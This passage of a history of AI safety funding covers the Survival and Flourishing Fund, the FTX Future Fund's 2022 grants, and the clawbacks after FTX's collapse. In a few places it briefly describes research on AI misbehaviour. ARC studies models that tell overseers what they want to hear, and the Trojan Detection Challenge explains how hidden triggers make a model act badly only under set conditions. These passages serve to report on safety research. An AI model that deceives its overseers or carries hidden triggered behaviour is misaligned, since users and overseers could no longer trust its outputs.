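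The last column shows how much depends on who directs the money. SFF had three panels that year, with six recommenders on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. The Fairness Track was meant to support uses of AI that help disadvantaged people, and the Freedom Track to prevent concentrations of power, but every panel could fund any eligible applicant. The Fairness recommenders directed 5% of all the money but 36% of what the university groups received. The Freedom recommenders gave these groups 2% of the $14 million they directed. If Tallinn had let the Fairness panel direct more, universities would probably have received more, and more of their research would have been about present harms.

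SFF supports a good deal of mathematical research outside universities. In 2025 it recommended about $1.7 million for two small organisations, AFFINE and CORAL, and for research led by Sam Eisenstat, John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor. They all work on agent foundations or closely related theory. Together they got more than all five university groups, and MIRI received another $1.6 million. SFF has probably helped keep this research going since MIRI turned to policy.

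SFF has sometimes chosen the research topic itself. In 2024 it held a separate round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms built into computer chips that could check or enforce rules about how people use the chips. It expected to spend between $1 million and $4 million and ended up spending $4.1 million. Engineers who had never considered the subject could see that money was available for it, so the round was a more direct attempt to create research than a general grant to a lab.

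Most of SFF's giving now goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an analysis of that year's 89 recommended organisations, estimated that $29.4 million of the $34.2 million it counted went to AI and $2.6 million to protection against biological threats. Its author thought earlier rounds had been more varied, with more money for reducing the risk of nuclear war, but had not analysed them in the same detail. Several of the organisations had recently moved into AI.

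Long projects remain risky under this system. A round takes six to eight months, recommenders change, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) warns that a past grant does not mean an applicant will get another. Even during Tallinn's five-year pledge, no lab had five years of funding from it. The size of a round is also hard to predict, and in the first half of 2023 SFF distributed $21 million after estimating $10 million. It is easier for a professor to spend such money on equipment or a short research post than to promise a student funding for a full doctorate.

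### One donor and many recommenders

The recommenders disagree, and SFF gives individual enthusiasm more weight than consensus. Its announcement says the system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund. The Main Track directed $559,000 to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, although at least two recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation. The Cornell lab got its whole grant from a panel that gave MIRI nothing. If only Tallinn had read the applications, some of these groups might have received no money.

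But Tallinn decides how much each recommender's opinion counts. SFF had expected the Freedom and Fairness panels to direct $2–4 million each in 2025, but the Freedom panel directed $14 million and the Fairness panel $1.8 million. The recommenders' scores and SFF's rules also affected these sums, but a gap this wide suggests that Tallinn valued the Freedom panel's judgement much more highly. His published priorities also guide the speculators, who control entry to the main round. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant.

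Many of the people involved also know one another's work well. The named Main Track recommenders in 2025 included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who both lead MIRI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the first executive director of Tallinn's Cambridge centre. Three of the nine recommenders named that year also appeared in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, helped develop the software for the process and was recommended for $1.3 million.

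These connections do not show that anyone voted money to their own organisation. SFF recommenders with a conflict of interest normally cannot fund the group concerned. MIRI's grant fits that rule, since the Freedom Track directed $1,561,000 to MIRI and the Main Track only $46,000. The likelier problem is that people with similar training and friends find the same ideas promising. Tallinn has said that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew about it was in the San Francisco Bay Area or at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so he found his collaborators there. He cited this, along with the better options he saw in America, to explain why a European donor spends so much there.

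The S-process may also cover only part of his giving. His endpoint grants in 2024 were more than twice the total of that year's two SFF rounds. Some of the difference may come from the timing of payments, but Tallinn can also make grants that were not endorsed through the process. In 2024 SFF also set up an Initiative Committee, which gives money without waiting for applications.

SFF tried to reach new people with its 2026 plan, which totaled $20–40 million and included separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and technologies that enhance human abilities, each with its own expert recommenders. Lightcone has opened a version of the S-process to other donors on a platform called Lightcone Commons. More donors would make the field less dependent on Tallinn, but his network could gain influence if they all relied on the same evaluators.

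In 2025 SFF also began offering matching pledges, under which Tallinn pays part of a grant only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Tallinn called this an experiment to help applicants find more donors, because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". Applicants can refuse, but those who accept get a boost in the evaluation and choose the matching rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar. About $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations depended on such matches. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose the lowest rate, so it had to raise about $2.8 million from other donors to collect its full $696,000.

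## What the FTX Future Fund paid for in 2022

The FTX Future Fund committed about $132 million in its first four months, more than SFF announced in all its grant rounds from 2020 to 2024. The money came from the owners of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that investors valued at $32 billion. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, less than nine months after the fund opened.

### The exchange, the trading firm and the foundation

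Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in 2019. Customers deposited dollars or tokens and traded one for the other, and FTX charged fees on the trades. Bankman-Fried also owned most of Alameda Research, a firm he had started in 2017 to trade cryptocurrency for its own profit. FTX should have kept deposits separate from Alameda's trading because they were its customers' property, but the public learned when the companies failed that it had not.

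Bankman-Fried had decided at 20 to "earn to give", which in effective altruism means making as much money as possible to donate it. He was the main donor to the FTX Foundation. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, also made large contributions, as did FTX's other founder, Gary Wang, and its head of engineering, Nishad Singh. The Future Fund was the part of the foundation concerned with humanity's long-term prospects.

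The Future Fund opened on 28 February 2022 with a team of four. Nick Beckstead, its chief executive, had been a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. The others were Leopold Aschenbrenner, a recent graduate in economics, and two philosophers, Ketan Ramakrishnan and effective altruism co-founder William MacAskill. They planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought they might give as much as $1 billion. Safe AI was one of about ten areas of interest, alongside pandemics, economic growth, relations between great powers and the governance of space.

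One reader of the launch announcement asked what the fund would add, since Open Philanthropy already seemed to have more money than good projects. The fund's team replied that its work was "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's and that they had very similar worldviews. The team hoped that new ways of giving money away would lead to projects that nobody would otherwise have started.

### Three routes to a grant

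For its open call, the fund published a long list of project ideas and gave people three weeks to apply. It received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69 of them, or 4%. Applicants could request any amount, and some asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

The second route was regranting, which Tallinn was also trying through SFF's speculators. The Future Fund (2022) started with 21 regrantors and had more than 100 by April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. It checked their recommendations mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and let them judge whether a project was good. One grantee, writing in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* after the collapse, described "some but not much oversight". The fund kept the regrantors' names private and paid them according to the quantity and quality of their grants. This gave them a reason to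 make grants, but more than half had made none by mid-June.

Staff also initiated grants themselves. This route was the least novel and the most expensive because it included large grants to established organisations, such as $15 million for the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy and about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

A progress report that the Future Fund (2022) published at the end of June gives these figures, which do not add up exactly because of rounding:

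| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Of which for AI | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Initiated by staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

The fund could decide quickly because few people had to agree. It had no specialists in charge of individual subjects, and it usually approved a regrantor's recommendation within 72 hours. Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, had a law firm's job offer that was about to expire when a regrantor proposed paying him to work on biosecurity instead. The fund approved the grant within a day, and he took it. Most applicants to the open call had an answer in about two weeks, although reviewing applications took twice as much staff time as the fund had hoped.

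Universities were not used to this speed. An administrator at the University of California, Santa Cruz, applied and then had to ask in the public comments under the launch announcement for the foundation's full name, its address and proof that it legally existed. The fund capped university overheads at 10% of a project's direct costs, lower than the 15% that FLI allowed in 2015.

### How much went to AI

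AI received about 15% of the money in the June report, less than effective altruism ($34 million) or protection against pandemics and other catastrophes ($30 million). Estimates of about $32 million for AI safety cover a longer period, from February to August, so they are not a share of the $132 million. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a summary of reporting by the *New York Times*, gives a similar figure of $30 million.

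These totals are all approximate. The June report counts investments in companies as well as grants, and the fund's categories overlap. For example, the fund didn't list the $2 million it gave Lightcone Infrastructure as AI funding, although the money helped pay for LessWrong, where many alignment researchers publish. The public list of grants also changed. In the autumn, one reader noticed that a $470,000 grant to a charity incubator, visible at the end of August, had disappeared.

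The largest AI grants with a known recipient, and some typical small ones, were:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million | Research and training |
| Ought | $5 million | An AI research assistant whose reasoning people can check |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell University | $1.5 million | Mathematical theory of alignment |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | Theory of alignment |
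| ML Safety Scholars | up to $490,000 | A summer course for students |
| AI Impacts | up to $250,000 | A survey of AI researchers |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $50,000 | Prizes for finding hidden behaviour in AI models |
| Andi Peng | $42,600 | Salary and computing for alignment research |
| Prizes at a computer vision conference | $30,000 | Papers on robustness to deliberate attacks |

The $6.5 million figure for the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, comes from a later court filing. FTX made the payments between May and September 2022, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*. They may include money for the summer course, which the centre organised. The fund did not name the recipient of its one staff-initiated AI grant, worth about $5 million, but it could have been the centre.

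Most of the regrantors' 60 AI grants were small. Ought received $5 million, almost half of the total, and the other 59 grants averaged about $100,000. More than 20 went to university students, who received $3,000 to $20,000 each for a summer of research or study, mostly on AI safety. The ML Safety Scholars course taught machine learning and AI safety to up to 100 students over nine weeks and cost up to $4,900 per student. These grants were meant to bring people into the field at an earlier stage than FLI's fellowships did.

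Only one of the AI grants that the fund singled out in June, Levine's, went to a university research group. The grant was ten times the average project grant in FLI's 2015 round and supported Levine, his students and their collaborators in Cornell's mathematics department. Levine was known for work in probability and combinatorics, including models of how piles of sand collapse. The fund described his application as a notable example of an AI alignment project that it might not otherwise have considered. Few grants in the field's history come closer to paying an established academic to change subject, though Levine must already have been interested in alignment, since he applied.

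The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, studied how to make an AI system report what it knows rather than what its human overseers want to hear. The FTX money probably had little effect on this work. According to ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022), most of the grant was still unspent when FTX failed, and other supporters were happy to replace it.

### Three grants and their results

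Ought was a nonprofit building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. It proposed to make AI safer by having people supervise how a system reaches an answer. Suppose a model reads a medical trial and reports that the placebo was a sugar pill. A supervisor who sees only the answer has to read the trial to check it. If the model picks out the relevant paragraphs, judges each one and combines the results, the supervisor can find any step that went wrong. Ought hoped people could use the same method to oversee systems whose answers were too difficult for them to judge.

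In January 2023 Ought's researchers published a method for improving step-by-step programs by repeatedly finding the weakest step and splitting it up. It raised accuracy from 25% to 65% on the task of describing the placebo in a trial. Ought also had other funders, so this work cannot be credited to the FTX grant alone. Elicit, which academics use to search and summarise papers, became a separate company later in 2023. It is useful to them but only indirectly related to existential safety.

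AI Impacts, the group that had tracked the field's early funding, asked for money to repeat its 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. In the summer of 2022, it contacted about 4,300 researchers who had recently published conference papers, and 738 answered. Their combined estimate was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059, two years earlier than the estimate from the 2016 survey. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%.

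Campaigners and journalists often quoted that 5% in 2023. Only 17% of the researchers replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer, so the number is weak evidence about the whole profession. The survey was more useful for tracking how forecasts changed. When AI Impacts repeated it in 2023 with new funding, the forecast date had moved from 2059 to 2047.

The Trojan Detection Challenge was a competition at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. A trojan is behaviour that someone has hidden in a model so that it appears only under a particular condition. For example, a model might read road signs correctly except that it mistakes a stop sign with a small yellow square on it for a speed limit sign. Ordinary tests would miss this because they are unlikely to include the yellow square. Contestants received many networks and had to work out which ones contained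 trojans. In other parts, they tried to reconstruct the triggers or hide trojans from detectors.

Computer security researchers already studied trojans as a form of sabotage. The problem resembles one in existential safety, where a model behaves well in tests but dangerously in use. The fund paid $50,000 for the prizes, and the organisers held another round for language models in 2023. The $30,000 for papers at the computer vision conference had a similar purpose, and the judges were to favour papers that were more relevant to long-term threats than most robustness research was. For a few tens of thousands of dollars, the fund could bring a problem to the attention of hundreds of researchers who would never have applied to it for a grant, though it could not make them keep working on the subject.

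### A prize for changing the funder's mind

On 23 September 2022 the fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could show that its views on AI were badly wrong. A good answer could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. In the announcement, Beckstead and his colleagues wrote that their interest in AI depended on very difficult judgements that others had not examined enough. They thought it possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", or that they should focus on AI even more.

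The fund published its probabilities for three statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI roughly as AI that would transform the world as much as cheap programs that could do any human job.

| Statement | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, people will lose control of it, and humanity will go extinct or lose most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
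| AGI will arrive by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2100 | 60% | 30% | – |

An essay that persuaded the fund to cut its probability of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 9% would win $500,000, or $1.5 million if the fund cut it to 2%. The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions and the same for a standard critique of its position. It guaranteed at least six smaller prizes.

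The Future Fund offered prizes for arguments that its main programme was a mistake, which funders rarely do, and stated in advance what would count as success. To guard against its own bias, it planned to have a panel of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, look for entries that the fund had wrongly passed over. The panel could award them $200,000.

The probabilities were Beckstead's own, so critics would have had to change his mind or his colleagues' minds to win a large prize. The fund did not promise to read every entry and planned to rely partly on people it trusted to pick out the ones that deserved attention. The superforecasters would see only entries that readers had nominated or voted for. The announcement recommended numbered premises and explicit probabilities, a style more familiar on the effective altruism movement's forum than in computer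 science departments. Research that confirmed the fund's estimates could not win a top prize, however good it was. Beckstead acknowledged that this might encourage people to disagree, but saw no way to avoid it if the aim was to find information that would change decisions.

The prize attracted serious criticism of arguments for AI existential risk. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists an essay by Katja Grace of AI Impacts on weaknesses in the basic argument for existential risk. It also lists one by two Harvard computer scientists, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argued that AI would change the world but would not take it over through superior long-term strategy. Some of these authors might have written their essays without the prize.

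FTX failed a month before the deadline for the Future Fund's contest, and the fund never judged the entries. Open Philanthropy (2022) praised the fund's openness to criticism and promised to run its own contest. Open Philanthropy (2023) then offered a total of $225,000 for six winning entries, less than a sixth of the Future Fund's top prize, and accepted work posted for the earlier contest.

### The Anthropic investment

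Bankman-Fried's largest payment to an AI organisation was an investment rather than a grant. In the spring of 2022, he and his associates bought about $500 million of shares in Anthropic, a year-old company that had not yet released a product. This was most of the $580 million Anthropic raised in that round. FTX's bankruptcy managers later sold the shares to repay its creditors.

Anthropic does a great deal of safety research, and Bankman-Fried may have had that in mind. But the company could spend the money on whatever it needed, including the computers and staff to train commercial models. No university researcher could apply for any of it. Including the investment changes the picture of FTX's giving completely:

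| What is counted | Total for AI | AI's share of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| The Future Fund's grants and investments to mid-June | $20 million | 15% |
| The same, plus Anthropic | $520 million | 82% |

The *New York Times* counted more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI organisations. About 94% of that was for Anthropic. The others shared roughly $30 million, or a little over $400,000 each on average. The money available from FTX for AI safety research grants was therefore much less than the half a billion dollars reported in headlines, though still a very large amount for a field of a few hundred people.

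### Fast money and its critics

Many people in effective altruism were delighted with the fund in the spring of 2022. Lindmark (2022), in *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism*, thought it transformed what the movement could pay for, but the concentration of money in a few large funders also raised a worry about dependence. Several regrantors said that having a budget had changed how they thought. One said that when they noticed a good idea nobody was pursuing, they now asked how to make it happen. The fund liked regranting best of its three ways of making grants. It had not previously known about most of the projects its regrantors found, and each dollar granted took less than half as much staff time as in the open call.

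Others worried about who would benefit. One commenter on the launch announcement predicted that a small team judging short proposals in a hurry would rely on reputation and favour well-known people at elite institutions. Another doubted that anyone with a full-time job and no friends in the movement could come up with a fundable plan in three weeks.

The fund's own results partly supported these critics. It had hoped the open call would bring in capable outsiders, but most of the applications it liked came from people already in its areas or in the effective altruism community. Many other applicants seemed to have forced existing projects to fit its interests, as Open Philanthropy suspected some had done in 2015. Days after the bankruptcy, Fortune (2022) observed that a fair number of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and MIRI were effective altruists, as were many of the billionaires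 funding those organisations.

People also disagreed about whether the regrantors should be anonymous. Supporters of anonymity said publishing the names would bring regrantors too many requests and make them suspect every new acquaintance of wanting money. One supporter had heard from a former grantmaker who left the job partly because of the flattery. But the same supporter conceded that secrecy could hide favouritism and made it an advantage to live near the right people in San Francisco. After the open call closed, a researcher who knew no regrantor had no obvious way to apply.

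Another reader suggested ways to measure what the money achieved. The fund had scored its applications, so it could later compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. It had also partly randomised who received a regranting budget and who could only recommend grants, so it could compare those two groups as well. No other crypto donor in the field had data this good for measuring its own influence. The fund planned a systematic review of regranting for the autumn, and by November its whole team had resigned.

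## The FTX collapse and the researchers who lost their funding

FTX failed in nine days. On 2 November 2022 a news report revealed that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had created. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that Binance would sell its FTT. The token's price fell, and customers rushed to withdraw billions of dollars from FTX. FTX could not pay them, because Alameda had taken much of their money and spent or lost it. FTX stopped withdrawals on 8 November. Binance agreed to buy the company but backed out a day later, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year.

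Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund's staff resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the businesses behind the money. They warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. A second Fortune (2022) article reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September, but some of that money had never left FTX.

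### Unpaid, unspent and spent grants

Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, counted at least 20 researchers at top universities with grants of more than $100,000 each. The fund had announced more than $13 million in grants for university projects on all subjects. The bankruptcy's effect on each researcher depended on whether the money had arrived and how much of it was left.

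Korbinian Kettnaker had begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October. The fund had approved $158,000 for him but had not yet paid it. The grant would have covered almost three years of fees at £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000 a year. His college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find other money. He found none, put his place on hold and left the next day.

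A student in the United States had already received more than $150,000 and was trying to return it before anyone demanded it. The student, who spoke to Reuters anonymously, believed that hundreds of others at universities had each received between $10,000 and $50,000. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still had most of its $1.25 million and stopped spending it.

Other grantees had no grant money left to freeze when FTX failed. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, had received about $4 million and already spent almost all of it. These grantees were in the weakest position because a court could still order them to repay the full amount.

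### What a bankrupt company can take back

A bankrupt company's remaining property and legal claims form its estate, which managers collect and divide among the people the company owes. The managers can also make clawback claims, which are legal demands for money that the company paid out before it failed. US law lets them reach several kinds of payment:

| Kind of payment | What the estate has to show | How far back it can go | Earliest date for FTX |
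|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | The payment covered an existing debt and gave one creditor more than its share | 90 days, or a year for insiders | 13 August 2022 for outsiders |
| Intentional fraud | The company made the payment to cheat its creditors or delay paying them | Two years | 11 November 2020 |
| Payment for too little in return | The company was insolvent, or close to it, and did not get fair value | Two years | 11 November 2020 |
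| Similar claims under state law | Much the same as for the two-year claims | Often four years | 11 November 2018 |

Press reports in early 2023 focused on the 90-day rule, which may have falsely reassured some grantees. That rule is mainly about debts, and a donor does not usually owe anyone a gift. The two-year rules were a bigger threat. They covered every grant the Future Fund ever made, because it had opened only in February 2022.

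Charities are more exposed to these rules than suppliers are. If FTX paid a fair price for a computer, it received something of equal value, so its creditors were no worse off. The supplier can therefore keep the payment if it acted in good faith. A charity may also have acted in good faith, but it gave FTX nothing that creditors could sell. Spending the grant exactly as the donor wanted does not count as giving value to the donor's creditors.

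Suppose FTX paid $100,000 to a hypothetical AI safety charity on 1 June 2022, and the same amount to a supplier for servers. Both payments came 163 days before the bankruptcy, so the 90-day rule does not apply to them, but the two-year rules do. By November the charity has spent $80,000 on a workshop.

The estate can seek the full $100,000 from the charity, although only $20,000 remains. If the charity settles for half and pays its lawyers $10,000, it would need another $40,000. The server company owes nothing if the servers were worth $100,000. If they were worth only $70,000, the estate could seek the other $30,000 from the company.

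The estate has two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, so the charity may have to wait until November 2024 to learn whether it can keep the money. FTX's managers warned recipients that donating the money to someone else would not end the estate's claim.

A 1998 law shields some charitable gifts from clawbacks, but only if they came from individuals who did not intend to cheat creditors. Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, argued in a forum discussion that extending the law to gifts from companies and foundations would be a substantial improvement. Another participant replied that much looser rules would encourage failing companies to give money to charities once their owners expected a collapse. The same person pointed out that a charity at least gets some useful work out of a grant, while the people who lost their savings get nothing from it.

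### Who returned the money

In December 2022, FTX's new management gave recipients an email address for returning money voluntarily. In February 2023, it asked them to repay by the end of the month and said it might sue. John J. Ray III, the chief executive who made the request, was known for recovering money for Enron's creditors after the energy company collapsed in 2001.

The University of Toronto agreed to return all $492,119 it had received for a website that collects researchers' predictions about new social programmes. Reevely (2023) reported in *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K* that two other Ontario universities did not say what they would do. Stanford later decided to return its FTX money, most of which was for pandemic research. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford had received about $5.5 million between November 2021 and May 2022, so every payment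 came more than 90 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

Individual researchers had more reason to wait. About a dozen grantees had contacted Mark Felger, a lawyer, who told Reuters in April 2023 that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand. Their grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, and many planned to "sit tight" and watch the case.

ARC decided that its grant belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers and creditors. The choice was easy because ARC still had much of the money, but ARC thought the question was harder for groups that had spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started. ARC said it might reconsider if the customers unexpectedly got all their money back. In 2024 it returned the grant, minus legal and administrative costs.

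Whether FTX's customers got all their money back depends on whether it is measured in dollars or in cryptocurrency. In October 2024, a court approved a plan that would pay them, on average, 118% of what their holdings had been worth when FTX filed for bankruptcy, according to CoinDesk's *Delaware Judge Approves FTX Estate's Bankruptcy Plan* (2024). But the payments were in dollars, and Bitcoin had risen from $17,000 at the time of the collapse to $96,000 by February 2025. At the average rate, a customer who had held one Bitcoin would get about $20,000, roughly a fifth of the February 2025 price.

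The Center for AI Safety was less cooperative with the estate. FTX's managers wanted to know what had happened to the $6.5 million the centre had received, but a phone call in August 2023 and a series of emails in October did not settle the matter. On 25 October they asked the court to make the centre hand over documents. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) quotes their filing, in which they complained that the centre had refused to account for the money voluntarily and had not answered a formal request. The managers were asking for information, not repayment, and it is unclear whether the centre returned anything.

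The largest settlement with a group in effective altruism came at the end of 2023. Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, paid the estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Robinson, in *EV updates*, wrote that the money came either from FTX or from donors who knew about the settlement and supported it. New donors could therefore give to the charities' projects without paying for the settlement.

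Effective Ventures also reported that a law firm had reviewed tens of thousands of its documents and messages and found no evidence that anyone at the organisation had known about the fraud. It then decided to split its projects into separate organisations over the next year or two, partly because the collapse had shown the drawbacks of keeping them in a shared legal structure.

### Lightcone's lawsuit

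Lightcone had used its FTX grants mainly for LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and an office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk. FTX had also paid a $1 million deposit for a hotel that Lightcone was buying. The deposit was due back when the sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy, but the company handling the sale held on to it because nobody at FTX was available to collect it.

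Habryka had distrusted Bankman-Fried and warned colleagues about him, according to a comment under Beckstead and colleagues' resignation letter. He took the money anyway because doing so left other funders more to spend elsewhere and he expected it to come with more freedom. He did not foresee having to pay it back.

By early 2023 Lightcone had paid for its building work and run out of money. Its lawyers advised it not to answer the estate's messages yet, advice Habryka later thought was a mistake. Lightcone eventually offered about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 it had in assets and cash, but Habryka wrote that the estate rejected the offer without proposing another figure.

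The estate sued on 13 May 2024. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists the suit as a fraudulent-transfer case, which puts it under the two-year rules. The Center for Applied Rationality was Lightcone's legal parent. The estate wanted $4.9 million, including the hotel deposit, according to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue* (2024). Its complaint listed six payments between March and October 2022. Three were made more than 90 days before the bankruptcy, outside the 90-day limit, but the two-year rules still allowed the estate to sue over them.

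Lever (2024) reported in *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit* that the defendants asked the court in July to dismiss the "fatally flawed" suit. The two sides settled later that year for $1.7 million. Legal fees took about another 15% of what FTX had given Lightcone, and Lightcone's leader spent most of their energy on the case for a year.

Tallinn and the organisation behind SFF funded the settlement. In exchange, Tallinn pays only half of any later SFF grant to Lightcone until the withheld halves total $1.29 million. Habryka (2024) writes in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* that Lightcone had relied on FTX, Open Philanthropy and SFF, but FTX was gone, Open Philanthropy had stopped giving because of concerns about its main donor's reputation, and SFF's grants were cut in half. That left Lightcone with very roughly a sixth of its old funding. It was still working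 off the advance at the end of 2025.

### The last claims and the Anthropic shares

The estate filed 23 lawsuits on 8 November 2024, as the two-year deadline approached. The defendants included the exchange Crypto.com and the political group FWD.US (Fortune, 2024). Another suit sought $508,000 from Manifold Markets, which runs a website for betting on future events, according to OffshoreAlert's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al. v. Manifold Markets Inc* (2024). The estate was therefore willing to pursue fairly small sums, though suing a student over a $10,000 grant would have been expensive relative to the amount at stake.

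After the deadline, the estate generally could not bring new claims of this kind unless the recipient had agreed to an extension, so most grantees who had waited were probably safe by 2025. Other FTX cases continued. In May 2026 the law firm Fenwick & West agreed to pay customers $54 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fenwick & West to Pay $54 Million in FTX Collapse Settlement* (2026). Customers had brought that case against firms and promoters connected with FTX, not against grant recipients.

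The estate did best with the Anthropic shares, which had cost about $500 million. It sold most of them in March 2024 for more than $880 million (Fortune, 2025) and the rest that summer, for a total of about $1.3 billion. The profit was about six times what the Future Fund had committed by June 2022. The estate would have made far more if it had waited for Anthropic's stock market listing in 2026.

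Anthropic did not have to return FTX's money because it had given shares in exchange, which the estate could sell. Clawback law therefore protected this payment, the largest, but not the much smaller grants to nonprofits and universities. Money invested in a company's safety research is safer from the funder's bankruptcy than a gift to a professor would be.

### Replacement money

Within days of the collapse, Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for work on AI risk, pandemics and the growth of effective altruism. It expected the pause to last about a month, and promised to honour existing commitments and keep making urgent grants. It was willing to consider people who had lost FTX money, but they would have to compete with everyone else. It also planned to raise its standards, because the same budget now had to cover many more projects. A fall in Meta's share price had already reduced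 what it could spend.

Readers of the announcement disagreed about what the funder should do. One urged it to spend much more than usual for a year or so. Another replied that FTX's approval did not make a project worth saving, and suggested three-month grants to help people move on to something else. A third proposed asking the Future Fund's former staff which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about, since the staff had already done much of the evaluation.

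Open Philanthropy soon opened a separate call for applications from people whose FTX funding had fallen through. Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, offered emergency grants of under $10,000, and SFF encouraged groups that needed money quickly to apply for its speculation grants. These grants could support a person for a few months, but they were a poor substitute for several years of doctoral funding. Lightcone later ran its own grant round, Lightspeed Grants, which gave out about $8 million, according to Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure*.

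Much of the new money came from people who had grown rich on crypto. SFF's grant rounds grew by $24 million in 2023, an increase equal to about three quarters of what the Future Fund had given to AI safety by August 2022, though SFF also funds other causes. FLI used money from Buterin's gift to give ARC's testing team $1.4 million that year. Buterin also gave Lightcone $1 million, as did McCaleb, who had given MIRI its first large crypto donation.

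Few funders wanted to pay for clawbacks. Lightcone asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and SFF gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts. Paying such a claim funds no new research, which may explain why it was easier for groups to replace a lost grant than one they had already spent.

### What happened to the AI projects

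The collapse comes close to a natural experiment because a large donor disappeared for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. Any project that stopped at that point may have depended on the donor. The table covers the projects whose later history is at least partly known. The fund or the estate reported the sums, except those for Anthropic and Lightcone.

| Project | FTX money | After the collapse |
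|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $500 million (shares) | Kept the money and grew |
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million | Continued, and in 2023 organised a public statement on extinction risk |
| Ought | $5 million | Its research assistant, Elicit, became a separate company |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | about $4 million | Closed its offices and cut its budget, but kept LessWrong running |
| Levine's group at Cornell | $1.5 million | Unclear |
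| ARC | $1.25 million | Returned the grant and continued with other funders |
| AI Impacts' survey of researchers | up to $250,000 | Repeated in 2023 with new funding |
| Kettnaker's doctorate | $158,000 (never paid) | Put on hold |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $50,000 | Held again in 2023 |
| Contest for critics of the fund's views on AI | up to $1.5 million for a top prize | Never judged, and replaced by a smaller contest |

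No research topic in the table clearly lost its support. ARC continued its theoretical work, and competitors kept looking for hidden behaviour in models. This is not very surprising, because the fund existed for less than nine months, too short a time to build up a subject that only it would fund, and most of the larger groups it supported had other donors.

Levine's grant would be the best test of whether FTX's funding could have a lasting effect, because it had helped an established mathematician move into alignment. If the group dropped alignment after November 2022, that would suggest its interest had depended on the money. Cornell did not answer Reuters' questions in 2023, and how much of the $1.5 million the group received or kept is not publicly known.

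Lightcone shrank the most, from spending $8 million a year to $3 million. This overstates the loss, because the $8 million appears to include the one-off cost of renovating the hotel. Before then, it had spent an average of about $2.3 million a year, excluding construction. It decided early in 2023 to close its Berkeley offices, which it had opened before the Future Fund existed, according to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*. FTX money had helped pay for them. The hotel, now a conference centre called Lighthaven, partly replaced them.

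Lighthaven may be the clearest example of a project that outlived the donor who encouraged it. FTX had urged Lightcone to expand aggressively, so Habryka had never expected the venue to break even. It lost about $800,000 in 2024, but Lightcone forecast that it would cover its costs in 2025 because demand from conferences was rising. Researchers still meet in the building, which Lightcone might not have risked buying if less crypto money had been available.

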